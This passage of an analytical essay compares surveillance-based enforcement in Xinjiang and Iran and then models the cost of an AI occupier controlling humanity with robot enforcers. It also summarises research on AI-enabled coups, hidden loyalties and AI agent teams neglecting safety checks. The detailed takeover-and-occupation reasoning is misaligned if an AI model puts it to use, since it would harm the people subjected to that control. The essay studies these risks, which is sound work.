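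Some of the hiring probably had little to do with technology. Chen had used neighbourhood police posts in Tibet since 2011, and would probably have built them in Xinjiang even without the IJOP. Zenz and Leibold argue that police jobs also gave work to poor Uyghurs and made them responsible for policing their own communities. A government with these aims might keep its assistants even after cameras could do their work, so the size of the force does not show how many people the technology needed.

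Complementarity seems to better explain the police who staffed checkpoints and followed up alerts, because that work continues for as long as the platform runs. The cost of construction may explain more of the home visits. Under either explanation, *d* could fall below its 2017 level. The authorities decide what counts as suspicious, and if they stopped investigating people for using WhatsApp, they would immediately need fewer investigators. Better software could also dismiss many alerts before they reached an officer. The app that Human Rights Watch examined dates from 2017, when much of the platform still seemed to use simple if-then rules. Current AI systems could do much more of the reading and checking.

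In the example, however, software that did all the investigating would replace 5,000 officials but none of the 26,000 camp staff. To save the camp staff's wages too, the state would need a punishment that machines could carry out, such as the automated fines Iran has tried to use to enforce its dress code.

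## Iran's dress code: cameras against mass disobedience

Iran requires women to cover their hair in public. Since 2022 its government has tried to enforce the rule with cameras, a reporting app and text messages, which cost far less than street patrols. Offenders are easy to spot. Even so, by 2026 large numbers of women in Tehran and other cities were going out without a headscarf, and the patrols that used to arrest them had largely disappeared.

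Iran's case is one of domestic rule rather than foreign occupation. The government has registers of cars, phones and identity numbers, police who speak the language, and citizens who support the dress code. A foreign occupier would usually have less of each. Unlike an occupier, the government can't withdraw if the population turns on it. But it can stop enforcing a dress code without losing taxes or oil, while an occupier might take longer to give up something it had invaded to get.

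### From patrols to text messages

Before 2022 the morality police stopped women in the street and fined or arrested some of them. Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old they had detained over her headscarf, died in custody on 16 September 2022, and mass protests followed. Security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing the protests, according to AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026). The authorities then relaxed enforcement to avoid further unrest.

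Much of the newer system targets women in cars. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran obtained a copy of its reporting app, Nazer, and explained how it works in the *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). Police officers and vetted members of the public use the app to report women without headscarves in vehicles, entering the licence plate, place, date and time. The system flags the car for the police and immediately texts its registered owner a warning that police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. In September 2024 an update extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport.

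The system can use a licence plate instead of recognising a face, but the plate identifies only the car's owner, who may be the driver's father or a taxi company. An informant can also misread a plate or lie. Each of these problems raises *c*, the risk of punishment for people who comply.

In April 2024 the authorities also used drones to look for uncovered women in Tehran and southern Iran, and reportedly installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university. They seem to use cameras on major roads for this too, according to The Journal's *Iran increasingly electronically surveils women looking for headscarf violations, UN report warns*. Later that year courts summoned more women, sometimes using police pictures as evidence. Judges fined most of them and sentenced some to flogging, and at least one woman lost her bank account.

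The government also makes businesses help enforce the dress code. It closes cafes, restaurants and shops that serve women without headscarves, so owners who want to stay open have to turn these women away. Britain used tribal sheikhs in Iraq in much the same way. Police inspectors also visit workplaces, and one social media user quoted by Iran International described the anxiety at a company where most of the staff were women without headscarves.

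The state still wanted more enforcers on the streets. In April 2024 the police launched the Noor plan, which sent officers across the country to confront uncovered women. In October 2025 a Tehran official announced a volunteer force of 80,000 trained monitors, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). In a city of about nine million, that would be almost 9 monitors per 1,000 inhabitants, three times the ordinary police ratio. Later accounts from Tehran give no sign that anywhere near that many went on patrol.

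### Many warnings, few penalties

Iran's police announced early results in June 2023, after two months of texting car owners, and Amnesty International reported them in July. The UN mission's two reports give later figures.

| Period | Action | Number |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2023 | Warning texts to car owners | nearly 1,000,000 |
| April to June 2023 | Texts ordering owners to take a car off the road | 133,174 |
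| April to June 2023 | Cars confiscated | 2,000 |
| 2024 | Arrests under the Noor plan | at least 618 |
| New year holiday, 2025 | Public warnings | over 97,500 |
| June to October 2025 | Businesses closed | at least 50 |

In 2023 the police confiscated one car for roughly every 500 warning texts. The later figures come from separate counts, and the 97,500 warnings may include some that officials gave in person, but these figures also suggest that the state warned far more women than it punished.

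### Open disobedience and a suspended law

Women had been pushing their scarves back for years, and after 2022 many stopped wearing them. By September 2026, AP reported, some women in Tehran were also baring their arms, legs or stomachs. One resident in her thirties had gone to a government office without a headscarf. At another office, an employee who was supposed to enforce the rule helped a woman get around it by asking her to wear a headscarf only until she was past the entrance, according to RFE/RL's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?*.

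Other places changed less. A news agency report on the site Space War quoted a woman in Isfahan who had received a court summons over her dress in the spring of 2026 and who said officials were sealing cafes again. In Tehran, the authorities closed at least seven cafes and restaurants on a single day that July, according to *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026). Most of the evidence is interviews and videos, heavily biased towards Tehran, so the share of women who disobey is unknown.

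It is also unclear how much of the automated system still operates. DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025) reports that the warning texts stopped after Iran's twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. The UN mission found that women in Tehran, Gilan and Isfahan provinces continued to receive them during 2025. Both accounts could be right about different months or places.

The disobedience began before the wars, though the wars weakened the government. Al-Monitor (2026) traces the looser enforcement to the protests of 2022 and 2023, and says it continued through the war with Israel and the war that the United States and Israel began in February 2026.

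Parliament had tried to reverse the trend with a stricter "hijab and chastity" law, which provided for up to ten years in prison, fines of up to the equivalent of $12,000, and more surveillance. The law was due to take effect on 13 December 2024. A day later, the Supreme National Security Council announced that it had suspended the law for further review. Some members of parliament petitioned for the law in March 2025, but a year later President Masoud Pezeshkian had still not signed it. Pezeshkian opposes compulsion, saying "You can't create belief in people through force" in remarks carried by the American station KEYT.

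Other leaders did not object to force but feared its effects. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the supreme leader's father-in-law, said in September 2026 that wartime conditions prevented them from acting on headscarves as they ought to. Abdol Hossein Khosrowpanah, a senior cultural official, complained that whenever hard-liners raised the subject, "they say there's a war, let's not make trouble". These remarks explain the restraint of 2026 better than the decision to stop the law in 2024, before the war began. But a security body made that decision, which suggests that its members already saw enforcement as a threat to public order.

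### Why better detection did not help

When very many people break a rule at once, the state may know who they are and still be unable to punish them. Let *N* be the number of people who break the rule in a year, *a* the share of them that the state can identify, and *K* the number it can punish. If it punishes nobody twice, an offender's chance of punishment is

*r* = the smaller of *a* and *K* / *N*

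Suppose the state can identify 30 percent of offenders and punish 50,000 a year. If 100,000 women disobey, *K* / *N* is 0.5, so *r* is 0.3 and better cameras would raise it. If five million disobey, *K* / *N* is 0.01, and each woman would face only a 1 percent chance of punishment even if the state identified all of them.

Each woman who stops complying makes disobedience slightly safer for the others, and they can see her doing it. Mass disobedience also makes the rule harder to restore than it was to maintain, because police who could once deter a few offenders now face millions.

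A state can try to make up for a low *r* with harsher punishment. In the example, the penalty would have to be 30 times harsher to deter as much as before. Parliament's law did make penalties harsher. But long prison sentences use more of the state's capacity than fines and give people more reason to protest.

Fear of protest probably limited Iran more than a shortage of police did. One human rights organisation estimated that the authorities arrested more than 50,000 people in about seven weeks during the following winter's protests. They could therefore have arrested many more than 618 women in 2024, though even 50,000 would be a small share of several million.

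Officials held back because any arrest could turn into another case like Amini's. If one arrest in 100,000 sets off an uprising that costs the government $5 billion (both numbers are invented), each arrest has an expected cost of $50,000, on top of the officers' wages. Cameras reduce this cost only if they lead to a punishment that people find less provocative than arrest.

### The winter of 2025 to 2026

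Protests began on 28 December 2025, after Iran's currency collapsed, and spread to all 31 provinces. They were the largest since the 1979 revolution. Protesters soon went beyond demands about prices and called for the end of the Islamic Republic. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The UN mission cites reports that, the next day, the National Security Council ordered security forces to crack down "without any restraint".

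The government sent in special police, the Revolutionary Guards (whose job is to protect the regime), the Basij militia and plainclothes agents. Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw them fire on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. A police commander denied that his officers had used firearms against protesters.

Estimates of the dead differ by more than a factor of ten:

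| Source of the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 |
| Human rights organisation cited by the UN mission | over 7,000 |
| Local health officials and another rights group | 30,000 to 43,000 |

The first two figures include members of the security forces. Nobody has confirmed the highest estimates. The blackout and Iran's refusal to admit the UN investigators have made a precise count difficult.

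The blackout kept protesters from contacting one another and hid the killing from the rest of the country. It also disabled some of the state's own tools, since the state cannot text warnings to people when the mobile network is down. The government evidently thought that cutting off people's phones was more useful in an emergency than sending messages to them.

Surveillance may have mattered more after the crowds had gone, when officers had to find many of the people they arrested. Cameras and phone records could have helped, but it is unclear how often they did. Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on Iran, emphasised lethal force, communications blackouts and charges that carry the death penalty, according to HRANA (2026), an Iranian human rights news agency. The government stopped the January protests mainly with armed men willing to shoot, but it did not end the opposition, and protests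 began again in February and November 2026.

### Would automatic punishment remove the limit?

If a machine could punish offenders as easily as it detects them, *K* would rise to the number of known offenders. The state could deduct a fine from a bank account without a court hearing, a police van or a prison cell. With five million offenders and 30 percent of them identified, *r* would rise back from 0.01 to 0.3, and better cameras would again increase it.

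Filterwatch (2025), a project that monitors Iran's internet controls, argues that Iran has redesigned enforcement of its dress code rather than abandoned it. It describes a leaked plan in which cameras identify uncovered women and trigger text warnings in three stages, the last for people the authorities consider hostile. The authorities have also closed women's Instagram accounts, revoked business licences and suspended SIM cards, mostly those of activists and journalists but also some belonging to ordinary women.

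When the authorities suspend a SIM card, its owner loses access to banking and other services, so she has to contact them herself and they don't need to send anyone to arrest her. Some people had to sign a pledge or delete their accounts to get their numbers back, and some paid up to 80 million rials. That was about $55 at the market exchange rate of December 2025, though Filterwatch values it at several hundred dollars.

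The government loses little by disconnecting a few thousand people this way. Disconnecting millions would keep them from working, shopping and paying bills, and the government would lose some of the output it taxes. More than half of Iran's Instagram shop owners and content creators are women, according to Filterwatch. Officials would also have to handle requests to restore service, so the punishment is less automatic than it appears. Small fines would avoid most of these problems.

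It is harder to say whether fines would also avoid unrest. A fine deducted from an account involves no death to mourn and no arrest for a crowd to obstruct. Filterwatch thinks the quieter methods carry less political risk, and the lack of a national uprising over SIM card suspensions is consistent with that, though the state has suspended relatively few. But the winter protests began when the currency collapsed and people lost money. That loss was far greater than a $55 fine, but it shows that financial harm can bring people into the streets without any contact with the police.

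Iran has never automatically fined everyone its cameras could identify, so its experience can't settle the question. The suspension of the 2024 law is some evidence that officials doubted they could do this safely, but the law also contained long prison terms, and officials may have feared the public reaction to those more than the reaction to the fines.

Automatic fines would work best against people who would lose more by paying than by covering their hair. Many of the protesters in January wanted to overthrow the government and stayed in the streets while soldiers and militiamen were shooting. Fines taken from their bank accounts would probably not have sent them home.

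## An AI as occupier: what machine enforcement would cost

Deducting a fine from a bank account takes almost no labour, but an occupier also has to close roads, search houses and guard prisons. Suppose machines did all of this for an AI that had already defeated the world's armies. The Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems could win such a war without being more intelligent than humans. It estimates that the computers used to train the first AI with human-level skills could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and build weapons. The essay is about winning the war, but an AI that then wanted to rule people rather than kill them would have to control 8.3 billion of them.

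### The bill for the whole world

The estimate uses these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 8.3 billion | Current world population |
| Enforcers per 1,000 people | 3, 20 or 40 | Ordinary police, the planners' usual figure, and the IDA team's cautious one |
| Yearly cost of one enforcer | $1 million, $100,000 or $10,000 | Roughly an American soldier at war, a European police officer, and a cheap future robot |
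| Work done by one machine | The same as one person | Invented |
| Help from local police and officials | None | Invented, and harsh on the occupier |
| Aim | To keep people alive and working | Invented |

Multiplying the first three gives the yearly cost of the enforcers alone:

| Enforcers per 1,000 | Number of enforcers | At $1 million | At $100,000 | At $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.9 million | $24.9 trillion | $2.49 trillion | $0.25 trillion |
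| 20 | 166 million | $166 trillion | $16.6 trillion | $1.66 trillion |
| 40 | 332 million | $332 trillion | $33.2 trillion | $3.32 trillion |

The world produces about $120 trillion a year, so nobody could pay for 20 enforcers per 1,000 people at $1 million each. At $100,000 each, they would cost about 14 percent of world output, a heavy burden but a much smaller share than Germany took from France. At $10,000 each, they would cost less than the roughly $2.7 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces in 2024.

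Enforcer density matters less than it did for human armies. Going from 3 to 40 enforcers per 1,000 people multiplies the total cost by 13, but the most expensive enforcer costs 100 times as much as the cheapest. The question is whether a machine that costs $10,000 or even $100,000 a year could do an enforcer's work.

### What a machine costs in 2026

Humanoid robots are the obvious candidates because their roughly human shape could let them use the same stairs, doors and vehicles as human police. The Chinese company Unitree earned 868 million yuan from them in 2025, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). It sold 5,215, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026), so the average price was about 166,000 yuan, or $24,000. Its rival UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids and related services for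 about 820 million yuan, or about $110,000 per robot. Western models can cost more. In *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, Edwards (2026) reports that a leading developer put its cost at several hundred thousand dollars per robot.

Estimating *w*, the yearly cost of an enforcer, from a machine's purchase price also requires its working hours, repair costs and lifespan. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, reports that customers leasing Digit, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility, pay about $102,000 a year for the robot, its software and maintenance, plus a $25,000 set-up fee. Spreading the set-up fee over the robot's five-year life brings the total to about $107,000 a year. The hourly cost is $51 if Digit works 40 hours a week and $17 if it works two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week.

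Rojas also reports that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At that rate, a Digit on the longer schedule would do the work of one and a half full-time people, at about $71,000 per person replaced. On the 40-hour schedule it would do half a person's work, so replacing one full-time worker would cost $214,000. The $100,000 case is therefore close to today's prices, but those prices are for lifting plastic boxes in a warehouse. Agility's robots have worked about 65,000 hours for customers in nearly three years, about as many hours as 31 full-time employees work in one year.

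The $10,000 case needs a much cheaper machine. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a price of $100,000 and assumes that costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. Ten doublings would bring the price down to about $10,000. If the robot lasted three years and maintenance cost a third of its price each year, the yearly cost would be:

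$3,300 (robot) + $3,300 (maintenance) + $260 (electricity) ≈ $6,900

This leaves out the cost of computing. Todd estimated that running the robot's AI cost up to $10 an hour in early 2025 and expected that to fall about threefold each year. At that pace it would now cost a little over $1 an hour, or about $10,000 a year for a robot that ran nonstop. So even Todd's cheap robot would exceed the $10,000 target until computing costs fell further, unless it spent most of its time on work that needs little computing, such as standing at a gate.

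Drones used only for surveillance are already in this price range. A small camera drone costs a few thousand dollars and flies for about 40 minutes, so keeping one above a street all year takes about 13,000 flights. Assuming a $200 battery lasts 300 flights, the batteries cost about $9,000 a year. Staffing a sentry post around the clock takes four or five people, which costs more than €400,000 a year at European police rates. A fixed camera would be cheaper than either the drone or the sentries.

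### What the machines can do

The robots closest to ordinary police work are directing traffic in China. Hangzhou has had 15 of them since May 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). They move on wheels between fixed positions at road junctions, spot cyclists without helmets and pedestrians who cross against the signal, and tell them to stop. Their maker, SUPCON, says they have given more than 170,000 warnings, about a hundred per robot per day, and that riding without a helmet and crossing stop lines fell by over 40 percent.

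The robots cannot make anyone obey. When one records an offence, it sends the file to a police centre, where an officer decides what to do (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). Most people in Hangzhou heed a robot's warning because they accept traffic rules and know that the police can enforce them. In an occupied city, a robot that can only warn might be about as effective as Iran's text messages.

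Other police forces are still experimenting. A police centre that tested a four-legged robot and a humanoid found them unready to patrol public streets, because they could do little beyond basic routines and factory-programmed movements (iProfesional, *Evalúan el uso de robots cuadrúpedos y humanoides en la policía*, 2026). Police in Ohio spent $67,000 on a wheeled patrol robot and soon regretted it (Antipov, *Робокоп с Aliexpress*, 2026). Seattle's bomb squad was happier with its robot dog and plans to buy a second, although the first cost $360,000 (TechSpot, *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog*, 2026). Singapore wants humanoids to work beside its officers on routine and dangerous tasks by 2028 (Sun, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, 2026).

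| Enforcement task | Who or what does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a street, read a number plate, recognise a face | Machines, routinely |
| Send a warning or suspend an account | Machines, often after an official approves |
| Follow or kill a person outdoors | Drones, usually with a human operator |
| Patrol a crowded pavement | People, with a few robots on trial |
| Search a flat, arrest someone who struggles, guard prisoners | People |

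Machines cannot yet do the physical work that falls between warning people and killing them, such as making arrests. An arrest is harder than either because the enforcer has to overpower someone without seriously hurting them, often on a staircase or in front of a hostile family. Robots are improving quickly, and nothing suggests that they will remain unable to make arrests. But for now, *w* for this work is still a person's wage.

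### Building and running the force

Sources disagree on how many humanoids the industry makes. 廖 reports that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97 percent of the world total. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two lower worldwide counts for the same months, 22,000 and 19,100. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports that Unitree, one of the two largest makers, had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by August. On any of these counts, the world has far less than one percent of the 166 million that the middle case requires.

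Xinhua's *China's Unitree launches IPO process amid humanoid robotics boom* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that yearly shipments of humanoid robots will exceed 510,000 by 2030, after growing by almost 95 percent a year. If that growth continued and each robot lasted three years, the number in working order would pass 166 million in 2038, but few industries have grown that fast for so long.

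An occupier that controlled the world's factories could convert car plants to make robots. Todd notes that carmakers produce about 135 billion kilograms of vehicles a year and that a humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If the converted plants were half as productive by weight, they could make more than 800 million robots a year, and he thinks the conversion might take under five years. At that rate, building the 166 million robots would take about ten weeks, and replacing a third of them each year would use about 7 percent of the plants. The comparison by weight is weak because a robot hand needs small motors, gears and sensors that a car factory does not make.

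Robots could also build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives a rough estimate that their number might at first double in about a year. One method compares the annual output of American factories with the value of their buildings and machines. The ratio is about one half, which implies a doubling in two years, and AI management might shorten that. The other method calculates how soon a $100,000 robot could pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace might do $240,000 worth of labour a year and pay for itself in five months, but new factories take one or two years to build, which lengthens the estimate to about a year.

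Growing from 100,000 robots to 166 million takes nearly eleven doublings, or about eleven years at one doubling a year. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings, as production gets cheaper. If it doubles after every three, the total falls to about five and a half years. This assumes that robots can already do every job in the supply chain, including mining and repairs. Until they can, the occupier would need human workers to help build the robots that would control them.

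There might be enough copies of an AI to run an occupation long before there are enough machines for them to direct. Several hundred million copies would be enough to direct every machine in the middle case, and possibly all 332 million in the largest. For some years, an AI that had won a war might have plenty of analysts but hardly any guards. It would have to rely on human police, as Germany did in France, or on weapons that can destroy a town but not search it.

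Electricity would be a minor cost. At Todd's figure of 0.3 kilowatts each, 166 million robots running constantly would use about 436 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as France. That would cost about $44 billion at American prices. The computers that run their AI would use more.

Supervision could cost much more than electricity. Edwards, who runs the technology side of a robotics company, thinks that one person can oversee 50 or more robots if they call for help only when something unusual happens, and that the need for people will shrink but never disappear. With one supervisor for every 50 machines, the force would need 3.3 million supervisors at any moment and about 14 million to cover all shifts. That is 1.7 per 1,000 inhabitants, more than half the ordinary police ratio. However, Edwards is describing factories, where nobody is trying to confuse the robots. In an occupied city,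 unusual events would be common, and some people would cause them on purpose. A sufficiently capable AI could do the supervising itself, in which case Edwards would be wrong that people will always be needed.

### Nine wrong alarms in ten

An occupier whose force consisted entirely of obedient robots would still have to work out whom to arrest. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 resists, and that a surveillance system flags 99 percent of resisters and 0.1 percent of everyone else. No known system identifies hidden opponents nearly this well. In a country of 10 million people there are 1,000 resisters, and the system flags 990 of them. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,000 people, which is 9,999, so about 91 percent of the people it flags are innocent.

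In general, if *p* is the share of people who resist, *s* the share of resisters the system flags, and *f* the share of others it flags by mistake, then

innocent share of those flagged = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*]

| Resisters | Resisters flagged | Others flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.1% | 91% |
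| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.001% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 5% | 99.8% |

Catching every resister makes almost no difference. Better data helps mainly by lowering *f*, which has to fall a hundredfold before a large majority of alarms are correct. The last row is based on the 95 percent accuracy that SUPCON gives for its traffic robots, treated as a 5 percent rate of both false alarms and missed cases. Those robots look for things like missing helmets, which are much easier to see than an intention to resist.

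A second source of information could greatly reduce the share of innocent people among those flagged. If phone records and informers each wrongly flag 0.1 percent of innocent people, for unrelated reasons, both will flag only one innocent person in a million. About 1 percent of the people flagged twice will then be innocent. But mistakes usually have common causes. An innocent man whose sister belongs to the resistance will have suspicious phone records, visit a suspicious address and make his neighbours suspicious. If a tenth of the innocent people flagged by the first source are also flagged by the second, about half of those flagged twice are innocent.

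An AI would have an advantage here over the police in Xinjiang, who had to send someone to ask about every unusual electricity bill. It could read each flagged person's messages, compare their movements with those of known resisters and question them by phone, all without taking up an officer's time. These checks would lower *f*, but how far is hard to guess, because the system would have few confirmed resisters to learn from, and resisters would change their habits as soon as they learned from the arrests what had given others away.

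The 91 percent figure can also mislead in the other direction. If the occupier punishes everyone the system flags, a resister's risk of punishment, *r*, is 0.99 and a complier's, *c*, is 0.001, so complying is much safer even though most of the prisoners are innocent. That difference would deter a calculating person who knew these probabilities, but people can't see them. They see who disappears from their street, and if nine out of ten were harmless, they may conclude that obeying protects nobody.

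Repeated checks would make them right. If the system examined everyone daily and each day's errors were independent, an innocent person's chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 0.31

In practice, errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, so fewer than 31 percent would suffer one, but those who did would be in trouble almost constantly. The occupier could require much stronger evidence before punishing anyone, but it would then miss more resisters.

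### Enforcers who can refuse

An occupier has to pay human enforcers and also worry about whose side they are on. Germany deported the Danish police and executed a Norwegian officer who would not order an arrest. Machines don't need leave, and they have none of the ties that local police have, such as relatives in the crowd or a future in the country after the occupier has gone.

Several governments have fallen within days of their soldiers refusing to defend them. In Petrograd in March 1917, troops fired on demonstrators, and one of the regiments involved mutinied the next morning. Most of the garrison joined it, and the tsar abdicated three days later. The Shah's government in Iran collapsed on 11 February 1979, the day the army's commanders declared it neutral. In the Philippines in 1986, tank crews sent against rebel officers stopped in front of a crowd of civilians, and President Marcos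 fled soon afterwards.

These cases probably exaggerate the effect of refusal, because soldiers are more likely to desert a government that already seems to be losing. A single refusal may also change nothing. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him and found other commanders, whose troops killed hundreds of people or more. A government with machines, however, would not need to find a willing commander.

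*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that anyone who seizes power today needs many people to cooperate, and that those people can refuse. If AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need them. The paper describes three dangers. A head of state might build a workforce of AI systems loyal to himself instead of the law, somebody might build a secret loyalty into systems that other people trust, or a few people might have sole access to AI much stronger than everyone else's. Davidson discusses the paper in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

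Their proposed safeguards would restore some of the power to refuse. They want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and reject orders that would help a coup, and outside experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties. A police robot built this way could refuse to fire on a crowd. Whether an occupier gets obedient enforcers therefore depends on how they are designed, and an AI that built its own would have no reason to include the safeguards.

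Machines could also fail together, as Israel's defences did at the Gaza fence. If every unit ran on the same software, a single fault could disable them all. Mutiny can spread between human units too, as it did in the Petrograd garrison, but soldiers have different officers, home towns and opinions, whereas identical machines could share a defect from the start. An occupier could reduce this risk by using several different systems, but it would then have to prevent them from working against each other.

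### Lapses in teams of AI agents

An enforcer can also fail its commander without refusing anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of AI agents makes the same choices as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Missed cases were fatal in this task. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents could not do both, because treating the 27 patients needed to reach 95 percent cost more than the limit.

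In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest of the five models on another task.

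Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test whether the finished program was safe. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as somebody else's. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to give one agent authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the system and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

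None of these agents rebelled. They stayed within their assigned tasks, which is roughly what an occupier would want from a guard. But an occupation consists of many tasks that someone has to coordinate. Even if every machine obeyed, one might flag a man by mistake, a second might arrest him because he was on the list, and a third might keep him in prison because checking the list was not part of its task. These errors would raise *c*, and perhaps nobody would notice until the district revolted. Such lapses could also help the resistance, for example if a checkpoint let a suspicious lorry through because another unit was responsible for lorries.

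The experiment had nine agents writing software, which is very different from millions of armed robots occupying a population. The remedy also worked well, so an occupier could probably build something similar into its force. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a force will carry out its commander's purpose just because each machine follows orders.

### What remains of the bill

The invented country of 10 million people from the first section shows where the savings would stop. The last column replaces its 200,000 human enforcers with robots at €10,000 a year each. It also adds €1.7 billion to the cost of equipment and administration to cover about 17,000 human supervisors, and assumes the robots limit the losses as well as people did.

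| Yearly cost | People, 3 per 1,000 | People, 20 per 1,000 | Robots, 20 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers (P × d × w) | €3 billion | €20 billion | €2 billion |
| Equipment and administration (A) | €2 billion | €2 billion | €3.7 billion |
| Losses to resistance (L) | €10 billion | €2 billion | €2 billion |
| Total | €15 billion | €24 billion | €7.7 billion |

The cost of an enforcer, *w*, is the only term that could fall close to zero. It has nearly fallen that far for watching and recognising people, but it will not fall for arrests, searches and prisons until robots can do that work.

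The number of enforcers per person would probably rise as a result. With human enforcers, this occupier was better off keeping 3 per 1,000 people and tolerating the sabotage. The larger force becomes worthwhile once an enforcer costs less than about €47,000 a year. An occupier with cheap robots would therefore exert much closer control over places that earlier occupiers had mostly left alone.

*A* goes up because the occupier now needs factories, spare parts, computers and, at least for a while, supervisors. Even if the robots were free, the occupation in the table would cost €5.7 billion a year. More than a third of that would be *L*, which depends on what people do, not on the price of robots. If the workforce stayed at home and *L* returned to €10 billion, the total would be €15.7 billion, slightly more than the small human garrison cost. The political scientist Erik Gartzke forecasts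 that machines will make occupation cheap. That is plausible for the first row of the table, but an occupier that needs people's work would still have to get them to do it.

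## Where resistance would go if the enforcers were machines

In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expects cheap robots to make conquest attractive again. He thinks rich countries lost interest in it partly because occupation labour had become expensive. Capital could replace soldiers in battle but not on patrol, since "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control". It became cheaper to leave the policing to a local dictator and buy the country's oil or ore.

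Gartzke, in the lecture slides *Democracy and Robots*, describes this as a state's choice to make, buy or take what it wants. Suppose a state can buy a neighbour's ore for $6 billion a year. Taking it would cost $2 billion a year for mining, plus the pay of 100,000 enforcers. At $100,000 each, the enforcers cost $10 billion, so buying is cheaper. At $10,000 each, they cost $1 billion, and taking the ore saves $3 billion a year. Buying and taking cost the same at $40,000 per enforcer. Gartzke warns of a second colonial era in which countries with robots rule those that cannot keep them out. The warning assumes that resistance costs the occupier little once its enforcers are machines.

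### Opponents with no soldiers to shoot

When guerrillas defeat a stronger army, they usually do it by killing enough of its soldiers that its government decides the country isn't worth the deaths. Gartzke's example is Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu led President Clinton to withdraw. Destroying robots puts much less pressure on a government. If insurgents in the invented country of 10 million people destroyed a tenth of its 200,000 robots every year, and each cost €10,000 to replace, the occupier would lose €200 million a year, or 1 percent of what it would have paid the human garrison.

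Gartzke thinks opponents facing machine enforcers will do one of three things. Those who care least about the dispute will submit, often before any fighting starts. Others will hide and try to outlast the occupier, because a power that sends machines may not care much about the territory. But Gartzke acknowledges in the slides that a cheap garrison can also stay longer, so waiting may work less well than it did against American soldiers in Iraq. The rest will look for people they can still hurt, and attack the occupier's civilians at home or those of its allies.

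The attack from Gaza in October 2023 partly fits the prediction. Israel had moved many soldiers away from the barrier, and the attackers killed mostly civilians. But Palestinian armed groups had been attacking Israeli civilians for decades before the barrier existed, so automation can't be the main explanation.

Attacking civilians pressures an occupier only if it has citizens whose deaths it wants to avoid, and an AI would have none. It might have human allies, and the resistance could kill some of them to frighten others out of helping, as al-Qaida did to police recruits in Anbar. That would hurt the AI only as much as it needed those people. If the resistance destroyed the computers that run it, the AI would lose hardware and time, but it could restore the lost copies from a backup elsewhere. To do damage that mattered, its opponents would have to withhold or destroy something it needed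 and could not quickly replace. In the cost formula, they would have to raise *L*, the losses to resistance, since they could no longer make the enforcers expensive.

### The record of unarmed campaigns

Gartzke writes about armed opponents, but over the past century unarmed movements have won more often than armed ones. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who listed 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants. They counted a campaign as successful only if it reached its goal within a year of its peak. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), Chenoweth at first thought the famous unarmed successes were probably exceptions.

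Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the list to 2019. The list covers campaigns to remove a national leadership, secede or expel a foreign power. By then, 565 of these campaigns had ended.

| Outcome, 1900 to 2019 | Unarmed campaigns | Armed campaigns |
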